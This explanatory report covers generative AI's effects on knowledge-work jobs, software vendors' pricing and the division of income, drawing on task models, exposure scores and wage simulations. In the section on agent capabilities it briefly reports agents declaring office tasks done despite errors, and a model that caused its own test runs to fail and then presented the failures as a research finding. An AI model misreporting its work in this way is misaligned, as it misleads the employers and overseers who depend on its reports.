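# Economic disruption from AI in software and knowledge work: job losses, market concentration and the distribution of gains

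## Background: tasks, jobs, subscription software and who receives the income

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material in response to instructions. Programmers, analysts, support agents and office staff spend much of their workday on such material. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have tried to measure how generative AI affects these workers' jobs, the companies that sell them software, and the division of income between workers and owners.

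In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use American payroll records and report no economy-wide job losses associated with AI. They also report that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen behind in the occupations where AI could do or assist much of the work, but do not claim to know how much of this gap AI caused. Both findings can be true because AI takes over parts of jobs more readily than whole jobs, and because an employer can shrink a group of workers without dismissing anyone.

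### Tasks and jobs

A task is a unit of work, such as writing a unit test (a short program that checks whether another piece of code works). A job is a bundle of tasks, and a programmer's job includes many besides programming. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 about how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over the last five working days. Meetings and other communication took about 12% of the week, writing new code about 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing colleagues' code 5%. The other eleven activities, which took up the rest of the week, included documentation, security compliance, customer support tickets and training new colleagues. Only 8% of invited developers responded, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive at the time.

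Coding takes up a larger share of working time in other surveys. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reported spending 29% of their week on coding, 17% on meetings, 14% on debugging and 10% on running tests. The share depends heavily on what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites surveys with detailed lists of activities that put it at 11 to 16%, and another source that puts it at more than 60% by including debugging and cleaning up existing code.

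These shares limit how much time AI can save by writing code. If an AI system wrote all new code instantly and without error, the Microsoft developers would save a little over four hours in a 40-hour week, and the 21 developers would save nearly twelve. Saving more time would require AI to help with their other tasks.

In automation use, an AI system does a task in place of the worker, as when a programmer has it write the unit tests. In complementary use, the worker still does the task with the system's help, as when a programmer asks it to explain an error message and then repairs the fault. AI can also create or enlarge work, because somebody has to check what the system wrote. The 100 respondents in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) spent a median of about three hours a week reviewing code; 47% expected to spend more time on it in five years, and 23% expected to spend less.

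When a team of ten saves a tenth of its time, the employer can choose whether the team delivers more, works through its backlog, or delivers the same amount with nine people. Only the last option causes displacement, the loss of a job, or of demand for a kind of work, because a machine does it.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or that people already use it for. Researchers score it differently. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) describes a measure of observed use that gives automation full weight, complementary use half weight and everything else none. If an occupation has ten equally long tasks, two of them automated and four assisted, its exposure is 40%.

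An exposure score does not forecast job loss, and it can differ widely from actual use. Common exposure measures imply that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column on a national survey of workers, puts the figure at 16.8%. The column cites sensitive records as an obstacle. It also reports that workers in some occupations, such as special education teaching, use AI about twice as much as the scores imply.

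A separation is the end of a job by layoff, resignation or retirement. Employment can fall without a rise in separations if companies hire fewer people. Suppose a company has 100 programmers, ten resign or retire in an ordinary year, and the company hires four instead of the usual ten. It ends the year with 94 programmers and no layoffs, so a count of layoffs would miss the decline. Most of the loss falls on early-career workers, those in their first years of working life, because they are the people looking for a first job.

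### How subscription software earns money

Much of the software used in offices is software as a service (SaaS), which the vendor runs and customers use over the internet for a subscription fee. Workday (2026), which sells finance and personnel software, reports more than 11,500 customers. The vendor spends heavily on writing the product before it has any customers and on maintaining it afterwards, but serving one more user costs little.

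Many vendors use per-seat pricing, charging the customer for each employee who has access. This ties the vendor's revenue to the size of its customers' staff. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, told investors that strength in its "Core Seat" business was one of two themes behind its 2025 performance.

A software vendor that charges per seat can lose most of its profit when its customers cut staff, even if they are happy with the product. Consider a hypothetical vendor with 100 customers, each with 1,000 office workers. It charges $50 per seat per month, so its revenue is $60 million a year. Serving those users costs $5 per seat per month, or $6 million a year. Development, sales and administration cost another $40 million regardless of the number of users, so the annual profit is $14 million. If every customer cuts its office staff by a fifth, revenue falls to $48 million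 and the cost of service to $4.8 million, but the other costs stay at $40 million. Profit falls by 77%, to $3.2 million.

Customers can also drop seats without laying anyone off. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to plan and carry out many steps of a task. The market research company IDC (2026) argues that charging per user stops working once agents do the work inside business applications. Customers might also have agents copy a product or extract its data. Bratton, in *Figma and HubSpot CEOs Say They Aren't Fazed by Risks*, reports that 27 software firms had named AI agents as a competitive risk in their securities filings, up from seven in the same period a year earlier. Such worries had held down software share prices for months.

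Vendors can respond with usage-based pricing, which charges for computation, tasks or results, such as each invoice the software issues. Workday already counts AI usage, reporting 1.7 billion "AI actions" on its platform in the year to January 2026. Under usage-based pricing, revenue could grow even as the customer's staff shrinks. But each use of AI adds computing costs, so the vendor loses some of the advantage of serving extra users at almost no cost.

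### Where a saving in labour goes

The labour share is the part of national or company income that goes to workers rather than the owners of capital. For a company, income here means sales minus what it pays outside suppliers. For example, an accounting firm that bills its clients $1,000,000 a year and pays $600,000 in wages and $200,000 to suppliers has $200,000 left for its owners. Its income is $800,000, so its labour share is 75%.

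The firm then buys AI tools for $20,000 and needs $100,000 less labour. This leaves $80,000 to distribute, and the table shows the result if all of it goes to one group.

| Who gets the $80,000 | Clients pay | Wages | Suppliers, including AI | Owners | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | 75% |
| Remaining staff, as higher pay | $1,000,000 | $580,000 | $220,000 | $200,000 | 74% |
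| Owners, as profit | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $220,000 | $280,000 | 64% |
| Clients, as lower prices | $920,000 | $500,000 | $220,000 | $200,000 | 71% |

Lower prices can bring some of the work back. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity is 2, the firm's 8% price cut attracts about 16% more business, and if staffing grows in step, the wage bill rises from $500,000 to about $580,000. If the elasticity is 0.5, the wage bill rises only to $520,000.

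The $20,000 price of the AI tools can also change, depending on market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales. With many AI suppliers, the accounting firm can expect a price near the cost of the computing. With two or three, the price might be $60,000, and half of the $80,000 would go to the AI companies instead of the firm's staff, owners or clients. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, limit that price as long as they do the work well enough.

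### What AI agents can do, and how much work involves AI

By late 2026 AI agents could handle routine computer work. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reported that the best models scored 98% on 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint, working only from screenshots. The few errors came mostly from misread values, and the agents usually reported the work as done anyway, so an employer who needs accurate figures still has to pay someone to check them.

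Whole assignments from a real office are harder for AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave models its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results as it would mark a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models under test. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the exercise because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models and found that none of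 six met the standard for employees.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), published at the start of November, reported a best score of 12% on deliberately difficult professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. Much of the gap between 98% and 12% is due to the choice of tasks.

A common measure of AI agents' ability in software is the time horizon used in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how many hours a human expert needs, at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has warned since May 2026 that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Even a horizon of several working days would not mean that an agent could replace a programmer for those days, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and its experts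 work without the background knowledge that an established employee has.

The share of workers who count as AI users depends on how often they must use it to be included. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an August poll of US employees, 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance. In the survey behind the St. Louis Fed column, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 33% in August 2024.

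The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that employed adults used generative AI in 6.3% of their work hours in the second quarter of 2026 and saved 2.2% of their hours by using it. Averaged over users and non-users, that is roughly two and a half hours of use and 53 minutes saved in a 40-hour week. Workers estimated these savings themselves, so they are approximate. Use also varies among people with the same duties. Around 80% or more of computer programmers use AI, but no task in the economy has a rate of AI use above 70% among the workers who perform it.

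### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theorists start from assumptions and work out what follows, as in the example of the accounting firm's price cut. This identifies the quantities that determine the outcome, such as the elasticity of demand, but their sizes have to be measured.

In an experiment, researchers give an AI tool to randomly chosen workers and compare them with the rest. Because the assignment is random, researchers can attribute a difference in speed or quality to the tool if it is larger than chance would produce. The comparison usually covers particular tasks over a limited period and ends before the employer decides whether to hire fewer people.

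Labour market records, such as payrolls and government surveys, cover actual jobs, but AI did not spread at random across the economy, so economists often use difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. If employment grows by 2% in exposed occupations and by 5% in others, the estimate is a shortfall of three percentage points. It measures the effect of AI only if employment in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, and other changes, such as rising interest rates, may have affected them differently.

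A finding of no clear decline needs equal care. Meng and Chen re-estimated two such comparisons from the US government's monthly household survey and tested whether the margins of error ruled out an extreme case, in which every hour that workers reported saving turned into lower employment. Under their main assumptions, neither comparison ruled it out. Because AI is used in so few working hours, an imprecise estimate could miss substantial displacement.

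Adoption studies examine who uses AI, what they use it for, and how adopting firms change, but their findings depend on the source of the data. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared their survey of workers with records of conversations on AI platforms, which classifiers sort by task, usually without knowing the user's occupation. The classifiers labeled more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written materials, a task that the official list assigns to occupations with only 2.4% of workers. Conversation records also leave out everyone who does not use AI. In studies of firms, a link between AI adoption and hiring may not be causal, because a company that is already growing may do both.

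Company accounts record sales, costs and profits, so they can show whether a software vendor's revenue is shrinking. They seldom separate the effect of AI from the effects of a weak economy or a poor product. Share prices move sooner, but they reflect what investors expect.

National accounts divide a country's total income between labour and capital, so a change in the labour share would appear in them. But they don't separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that happened in the same quarter. The share of US work hours saved through AI rose by 0.6 percentage points in nearly two years, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in productivity.

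## What economic theory predicts

Economists use the task model to study how whole industries save labour and divide the gain, as the accounting firm did in the earlier example. In this model, employers give each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard version in a series of papers from 2018 onwards.

### The task model

Suppose an industry produces $100 of output by doing 100 tasks and always divides its spending equally among them. People do 60 of the tasks and machines do 40, so the labour share is 60%. AI then becomes able to do six of the people's tasks for 30% less.

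The immediate result is the displacement effect. People now do 54 tasks, and the labour share drops to 54%. If output stayed at $100, the wage bill would fall from $60 to $54.

The productivity effect offsets part of this loss. Saving 30% on 6% of the tasks lets the industry produce about 1.8% more at the same total cost. Some of the extra income goes to the people doing the other 54 tasks, which raises the wage bill to about $55. Output would have to grow by 11% to bring the wage bill back to $60. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" for technologies like this one, which replace workers but save little.

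New tasks can make up the difference. If companies create enough work that people do better than machines, and labour returns to 60 tasks in every 100, the wage bill rises to about $61. Employment rises and falls with the wage bill if pay per worker stays the same.

Economists disagree about how much new work generative AI will create. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu says nobody knows yet where the new tasks will come from. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason to doubt that new tasks will protect workers for long. They break work into elementary operations, such as reading a text or deciding whether to try again, and argue that new jobs only recombine these. Writing prompts for AI systems was a new job, but every operation in it existed before. An AI system that could perform all the operations could do any new job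 as soon as the job was invented.

The task model is hard to refute, because an economist can explain almost any employment figure afterwards by assuming the right number of new tasks. Testing it requires a count of new tasks that doesn't depend on the employment figures. If an industry automated heavily, created few new tasks and still paid the same share of its income to labour, that would be evidence against the model.

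The order of tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) also accounts for the time and effort of handing work back and forth between a person and an AI system. For example, a programmer might write a test, run it and repair the fault it finds. If AI does only the middle step, the programmer has to hand over the work and then take it back. Having AI do all three steps requires only one handover, so it may be more efficient even if the programmer does one of the steps better. Two occupations with the same exposure to AI can therefore lose different amounts of work.

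### How much more software will customers buy?

For a single product, the productivity effect depends mostly on the price elasticity of demand. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed per unit of software by 30%, labour is the only cost, and the price falls in proportion. The price is then 0.7 times its old level. With an elasticity of E, customers buy 0.7^(−E) times as much software as before, and each unit takes 0.7 times as much labour:

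Labour demand = 0.7 × 0.7^(−E) = 0.7^(1−E)

| Price elasticity of demand | Software bought | Labour demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | no change |
| 2 | +104% | +43% |

Customers respond only to savings that vendors pass on. If the elasticity is 2 but vendors cut the price by 15% and keep the rest of the saving as profit, labour demand falls by 3% instead of rising by 43%.

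The evidence on software is indirect. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, compared US software output, adjusted for price changes, with the number of software developers. From 2022 to 2025, output per developer grew by 6.0% a year, up from 3.9% between 2003 and 2022. Total output grew faster, by about 9.3% a year, so employers needed more developers. The number of developers reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared.

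If software prices fell as fast as productivity rose, these growth rates would imply an elasticity of about 1.5. The true elasticity is probably smaller, because companies would have bought more software over those years even at constant prices. The calculation also relies on a price index for a product whose quality keeps changing, and on only three years of data since ChatGPT. The longer record shows the same pattern, though, with output per developer rising by 150% between 2003 and 2025 and total output rising by more.

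Demand can stop responding to lower prices. In Bessen's example, the price of cloth fell for over a century while textile employment grew, but by the mid-20th century people had plenty of clothes and further price cuts no longer increased sales much. According to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), software may be far from that point because cheaper development makes it worthwhile to write programs for purposes that never justified the cost before. The paper leaves open whether demand will grow more than proportionately as costs fall.

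Even if demand grows that much, the work may not go to today's software companies. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) considers customers who have a small internal team build what they need with AI agents. The team has to copy only the functions the customer uses, not a whole commercial product. The world could then have much more software while vendors employ fewer people to write it.

Bessen's optimism about jobs depends on output continuing to grow faster than productivity. If output grew more slowly than productivity for a few years, employment would fall, which would suggest that demand for software had become less elastic.

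### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated the productivity effect for the United States with a short formula:

Productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu used the same calculation as the example above (6% × 30% = 1.8%). He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and assumed that adoption would be profitable within ten years for 23% of these, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested labour savings of about 27%, or roughly 14% of total costs. Multiplying the 4.6% by the 14% cost saving gave a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years, which Acemoglu lowered to 0.53% because later tasks would be harder for AI. MIT's article gives this as about 0.05% a year and reports a predicted rise in GDP of 1.1 to 1.6%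 over the decade.

Generative AI already affects a larger share of work than Acemoglu assumed for the whole decade. By workers' own estimates, reported on the FRED Blog, they spend 6.3% of their hours using it and save time equal to 2.2% of their hours. For every 100 hours worked, the tasks done with AI would therefore have taken about 8.5 hours without it, out of a total of about 102. That is 8% of all work, against Acemoglu's 4.6%. The time saved on those tasks is about 26%, almost exactly what Acemoglu assumed. With these figures, the formula gives a productivity gain of about 1.2%, roughly twice the ten-year prediction. But saved time raises output only if workers spend it on more work.

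The assumption about which uses would pay also looks dated. It came from a study of computer vision, for which companies often had to build their own expensive systems. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites an estimate that AI prices have since fallen 600-fold. But the price of the model is only part of the cost. The paper also counts the 45 to 90 minutes spent writing instructions for a medium-sized software feature, plus the time senior developers spend checking the code and fixing faults.

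The assumed saving of 27% came partly from an experiment in which customer support staff kept their jobs and received AI suggestions. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Luis Garicano argued that support is one of the first areas where companies can remove people. When an AI system resolves a request alone, it saves nearly all the labour on that request.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so small changes in them compound. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times his estimate. The formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific research. If AI raised productivity by much more than the cost savings on existing tasks could explain, the formula itself would be wrong.

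### When the remaining tasks become bottlenecks

The formula adds up savings task by task. In many jobs, though, one bad step makes the rest of the work useless, as when a program calculates correctly but leaks customers' data. In Epoch AI's trial on its own employees' work, meeting most of the requirements was not enough.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model such jobs by multiplying the qualities of all the tasks instead of adding them. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas works through the model in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* A worker divides their hours equally among n tasks, and each task's quality is proportional to the time spent on it. If AI takes over k of the tasks, the worker has n/(n−k) times as long for each of the others.

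In a job with five tasks and a 40-hour week, a worker can spend eight hours on each task. If AI takes over one task, the worker spends ten hours on each of the other four. The quality of those four rises by 25%, and because the model multiplies task qualities to get output, output rises by a factor of 1.25⁴, or 2.44. This assumes that AI does its task as well as the worker did, but output would still rise if AI did it only 41% as well.

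Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. It can raise a worker's pay when AI takes over half of the job, so they argue that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. The figure in the example is large because it assumes that 25% more time makes work 25% better. The gain is much smaller if a programmer who already reviews code carefully finds few extra faults in two more hours, as may happen. Even a large gain reduces employment if demand is inelastic.

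Imas also argues that the number of tasks in a job affects whether a company automates it. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If it is the last task that people do, the company saves their entire wages, but if 19 others remain, it still has to employ people to do those. Jobs built around a few core tasks are therefore at greater risk than a consultant's job, which combines research, analysis, presentations and dealing with clients. A reader commenting on Imas's post pointed out that such professionals might become steadily more valuable until AI could do nearly all of their work, and then suddenly lose their jobs.

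The focus mechanism would be too weak to matter if pay fell for workers doing an occupation's remaining tasks even though AI did the others well and demand for the product held up.

Jones and Tonetti apply the idea of bottlenecks, which they call weak links, to the economy as a whole. Their key assumption is an elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, meaning that more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. Suppose a software company needs code and decisions about what to build, and has one unit of each. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output is 1/(1/code + 1/decisions), or one half. An infinite supply of code would raise output only to one.

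In one simulation based on the history of American business, annual growth rises only to 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy in the simulation automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Most of the acceleration comes only once machines take over the last few tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly concludes that the large gains will come late.

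The historical part of the work has an unusual weakness because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks industries had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". A sharp rise in growth while people still did a substantial share of essential work would contradict the weak-link model more directly.

### What happens to wages under full automation

Bottlenecks protect workers only while there are tasks that machines cannot do. Korinek and Suh model what happens as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to perform all tasks that humans can. Capital in their model includes the machines and computers that do automated work.

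The table applies their model to an economy with one unit of labour. A unit of capital does as much work as a unit of labour in an automated task, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and the wage before automation is 1.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage with 4 units of capital | Wage with 9 units of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 3.2 |
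| 90% or more | 1.0 | 1.0 |

As automation spreads, wages rise at first because machines make everything plentiful except the work that only people can do. Later, too few of those tasks are left to occupy everyone, so some people go back to tasks that machines can also do, and competition pulls wages down to the cost of using a machine for the same work. This happens at 80% automation with 4 units of capital and at 90% with 9 units. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Once machines can do every task, wages collapse however much people save and invest.

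In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, AI automates office work quickly but leaves many harder tasks to people. Wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again. Wages don't recover in the two simulations that reach AGI, one within 20 years and the other within five. Society could prevent this by reserving enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs". Slowing automation would also help workers, but it would reduce output.

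*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) uses a different model and reaches a milder conclusion about wages. Computing power stays valuable because it is finite at any given time, so workers earn the value of the computing power their work saves. If the computing needed to do an accountant's work costs $30 an hour, the accountant can earn up to $30 an hour. Average wages end up higher than before AGI, but they stop growing with the economy. As computing power expands without limit, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

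Restrepo assumes that enough computing power, with suitable machinery, can do any kind of work, including physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops that assumption for some essential physical tasks and finds that human labour can then stay in demand indefinitely. An accountant would benefit only if they could move into that work.

Rising wages today don't count against either model, because both allow wages to rise before automation is complete. A better test would be an occupation where AI already does the whole job to the same standard. If employers there kept paying people far more than the cost of the computing, year after year, Restrepo's ceiling on wages would be wrong. Korinek and Suh's result would be wrong if wages kept rising with output after machines could do everything, even though no law or custom reserved work for people.

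### Why companies might stop training beginners

AI could disrupt careers well before full automation, because beginners' simple work often funds their training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano starts from the economist Gary Becker's puzzle that a company that teaches general skills may lose the trained worker to a rival. Law firms get around this by charging clients $400 to $600 an hour for a new lawyer's contract reviews, which covers the lawyer's salary during training. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm has to pay for the training without that income.

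AI also makes trained people more productive, which gives firms a reason to keep training beginners. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo compare the two effects using the ratio of a fully trained worker's output to that of a beginner who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

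A simplified version of the model shows where that number comes from. A beginner without savings will work for almost nothing if their skills grow at their discount rate, r, because the skills gained are then worth the wait. A longer apprenticeship gives the firm more years of cheap work, but the apprentice has to start at a lower skill level and so produces less per year. The firm's profit is proportional to T × e^(−rT), where T is the length of training, and is highest when T = 1/r. Over that period, skill grows by a factor of e. With a discount rate of 20%, the most profitable apprenticeship lasts five years.

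Suppose an expert produces $300 an hour and the ideal apprentice starts out producing about $110. If AI alone produces $100, nothing changes. If it produces $150, the firm can only use apprentices who already produce more than that, and training shrinks to three and a half years. The firm's profit from training falls by 6% in that case, and by 59% if AI produces $250. Below the threshold, further advances in AI could make entire careers unviable, according to *Training in the Age of AI*.

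Ide (2025) finds in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that society can lose expertise even if every beginner still gets a job. In the model, beginners acquire the skill of the expert they work with. For example, a leading expert with a skill level of 10 employs ten beginners. When AI takes over part of the work, the expert keeps six of them, and the other four go to a firm whose expert has a skill level of 5. Output rises at first because AI does the routine work more cheaply and the second firm can now find staff. But the average skill of the next generation is 8 instead of 10, and those people later train others.

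The beginners would pay to stay with the better expert, but they have no savings and can't borrow, because banks can't repossess knowledge if a borrower defaults. They also can't accept a wage below zero. As a result, they get a worse start and earn less later. The leading expert saves money and bears little of the loss to future employers and trainees, so the loss to society can exceed the expert's gain. In Ide's model, that loss can also exceed the value of the extra output.

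Ide also describes two ways technology could improve training. If AI lets the leading expert run two projects with six beginners each, twelve beginners learn from that expert instead of ten. New tasks for beginners have a similar effect. Ide judges that early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better than either of these, but nobody has yet tracked where the affected beginners went.

AI might also teach them. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than in an active-learning class. The tutor made them do the reasoning themselves. But the researchers tested the students right after the lessons and did not test them later without the tutor. The paper also reports a concern in medical education about "never-skilling", in which trainees who rely on AI from the start never acquire the skill.

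Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) discusses ways to pay for training, including public grants and contracts under which trainees accept lower pay for some years afterwards. Singapore already refunds employers up to 90% of wage costs during certified training. Rayo prefers that universities teach general principles, so that graduates start above the level of AI. All these models assume that human experts will still be needed, which may prove wrong. If AI overtakes the experts as well, a shortage of them will harm society much less, and the wage models above will be more relevant than these.

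To test Ide's model, researchers would have to follow beginners from employer to employer, because it predicts harm even when the number of entry-level jobs stays constant. Ide's displacement effect would be absent if the leading firms automated routine work and still trained as many people to the same level. If firms kept up long apprenticeships without subsidies in fields where experts produced little more than AI did alone, that would count against Garicano and Rayo's account.

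## Estimates of which jobs AI could affect, and forecasts of job losses

In the task model, AI's effect on an occupation depends first on the share of its tasks that AI can take over. Economists estimate that share with exposure scores. The best-known scores are based on judgements of what AI could do, while newer ones also use records of how people use it.

### Scoring an occupation by hand

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used O*NET, a US government database of 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. Raters judged whether a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, would let an average worker do each task in half the time or less at the same quality. They had to assume that the model could read about 2,000 words at once and knew nothing about the past year.

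A task counts fully if the model alone would halve the time it takes. It counts half if halving the time would also require extra software, such as a tool that searches a company's files, because someone has to invest in developing it. All other tasks count as zero, including those that need a lot of personal contact. Tasks the database classifies as core get twice the weight of supplemental ones.

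O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers* lists 17 tasks. VAView's *Computer Programmers*, a careers page based on the same data, labels four of them supplemental. The ratings in this table are illustrative and do not come from the study.

| Rating | Core tasks (weight 2) | Supplemental tasks (weight 1) | Total weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone halves the time | 6, including writing programs, correcting errors and writing documentation | 1: developing websites | 13 | 13 |
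| Extra software needed | 4, including trial runs and revising existing programs | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Not exposed | 3: consulting managers, helping computer operators, assigning work | 3: training staff, training users, working with computer manufacturers | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 4 | 30 | 17 |

The programmer's exposure is 17/30, or 57%. It would be 43% if only the tasks in the first row counted, and 70% if those in the second row counted fully. The 70% figure is probably closer to the truth now, because coding agents can read long programs and run tests.

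A job's score also depends on how raters judge individual tasks. The study's instructions classify negotiating a contract as a task that AI could speed up with extra software. A rater who classified consulting with managers, helping operators and assigning work the same way would give programmers a score of 67%.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% had at least half. The second figure depends heavily on the weight given to tasks that are exposed only with extra software. By the human ratings, it is 3% if those tasks get no weight and up to 49% if they get full weight.

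The raters were the researchers and people who had reviewed AI output for OpenAI, so few had worked in the occupations they rated. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, also rated the tasks. It agreed with the humans on 81% of tasks about whether the model alone would halve the time, which is only a little more than would be expected by chance. The humans and GPT-4 each marked only about 15% of tasks as exposed in this way, and two raters who picked 15% at random would agree on about 75%. Agreement was closer for whole occupations, where some of the errors cancel out.

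### What people use AI for

The Anthropic Economic Index uses a classifier to match anonymised conversations with Anthropic's Claude models to tasks in the same government database. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automation accounted for 77% of business uses through its API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, and about 50% of uses on Claude's website. Anthropic (2026) reported that complementary use had increased slightly in both by February 2026.

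*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines these records with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to calculate "observed exposure". A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it at work often enough. Complementary use gets half the weight of automation use, and longer tasks count for more.

Theoretical exposure was 94% in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure was 33%. Part of the difference is work that AI could speed up but Claude's users had not given it. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of Claude doing it. Legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checks can keep a task out of the records of Claude's use.

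Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry workers had 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, scored zero. The programmers' figure can exceed the 57% in the hand calculation because it weights tasks by the time workers spend on them and, once people automate a task that needs extra software, can count that task in full.

People use Claude disproportionately for computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of business use but only 3.4% of US employment (Yin and Ogut, 2026, *Who Uses AI?*). Yin and Ogut rebuilt the observed exposure score with different sets of usage data and repeated the same employment comparison. Replacing Claude's consumer data with its business data reversed the sign of the result, even though the model family, the classifier and the task ratings stayed the same.

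This also weakens one of the main arguments for using such scores. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the US government projects slower job growth in occupations with higher observed exposure, by 0.6 percentage points over ten years for every 10 points of exposure. The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues showed no such link on their own. When Yin and Ogut adjusted the usage data to match the workforce, the link shrank by 45%. They point out that usage records contain little information about people who have already lost their work to AI.

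Observed exposure doesn't measure how long people use AI, either. If the hours people worked with AI rose in proportion to the score, doubling when the score doubled, a comparison of the two across occupations would give a slope of 1. Meng and Chen found a slope of 0.23 across 22 broad occupational groups, with a margin of error that included zero.

### Clerical work and the global estimates

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, estimates exposure worldwide. In 2025, it and a Polish research institute used worker surveys, expert reviews and AI models to sort occupations into four levels of exposure. According to the ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, exposed jobs are more likely to change than to be replaced. Párraga Pérez (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, reports that only 3.3%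 of workers are in the highest level, and that clerical and digital jobs are the most exposed.

In the first version of the ILO's estimates, published in 2023, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond rated 24% of clerical tasks as highly exposed and another 58% as moderately exposed. In the other major occupational groups, at most 1 to 4% of tasks were highly exposed. Clerks spend most of their day on text and records, while salespeople and nurses do so only between other duties. Because rich countries have more office jobs, a larger share of their employment is exposed, at 34% against 11% in low-income countries, according to Aix-Marseille Université's *Generative AI and Jobs*.

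### Why a high score can go with more jobs or fewer

Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed whether AI would help the worker or replace them. The effect on employment depends on how much demand rises as prices fall. For example, if AI halves the time needed for half of an occupation's work, customers have to buy a third more of what the occupation produces to keep employment steady.

The US government expects the number of computer programmers to fall by 2034, from about 121,000 in 2024. But Bessen reported that the number of software developers, who do much of the same work, reached a record in early 2026.

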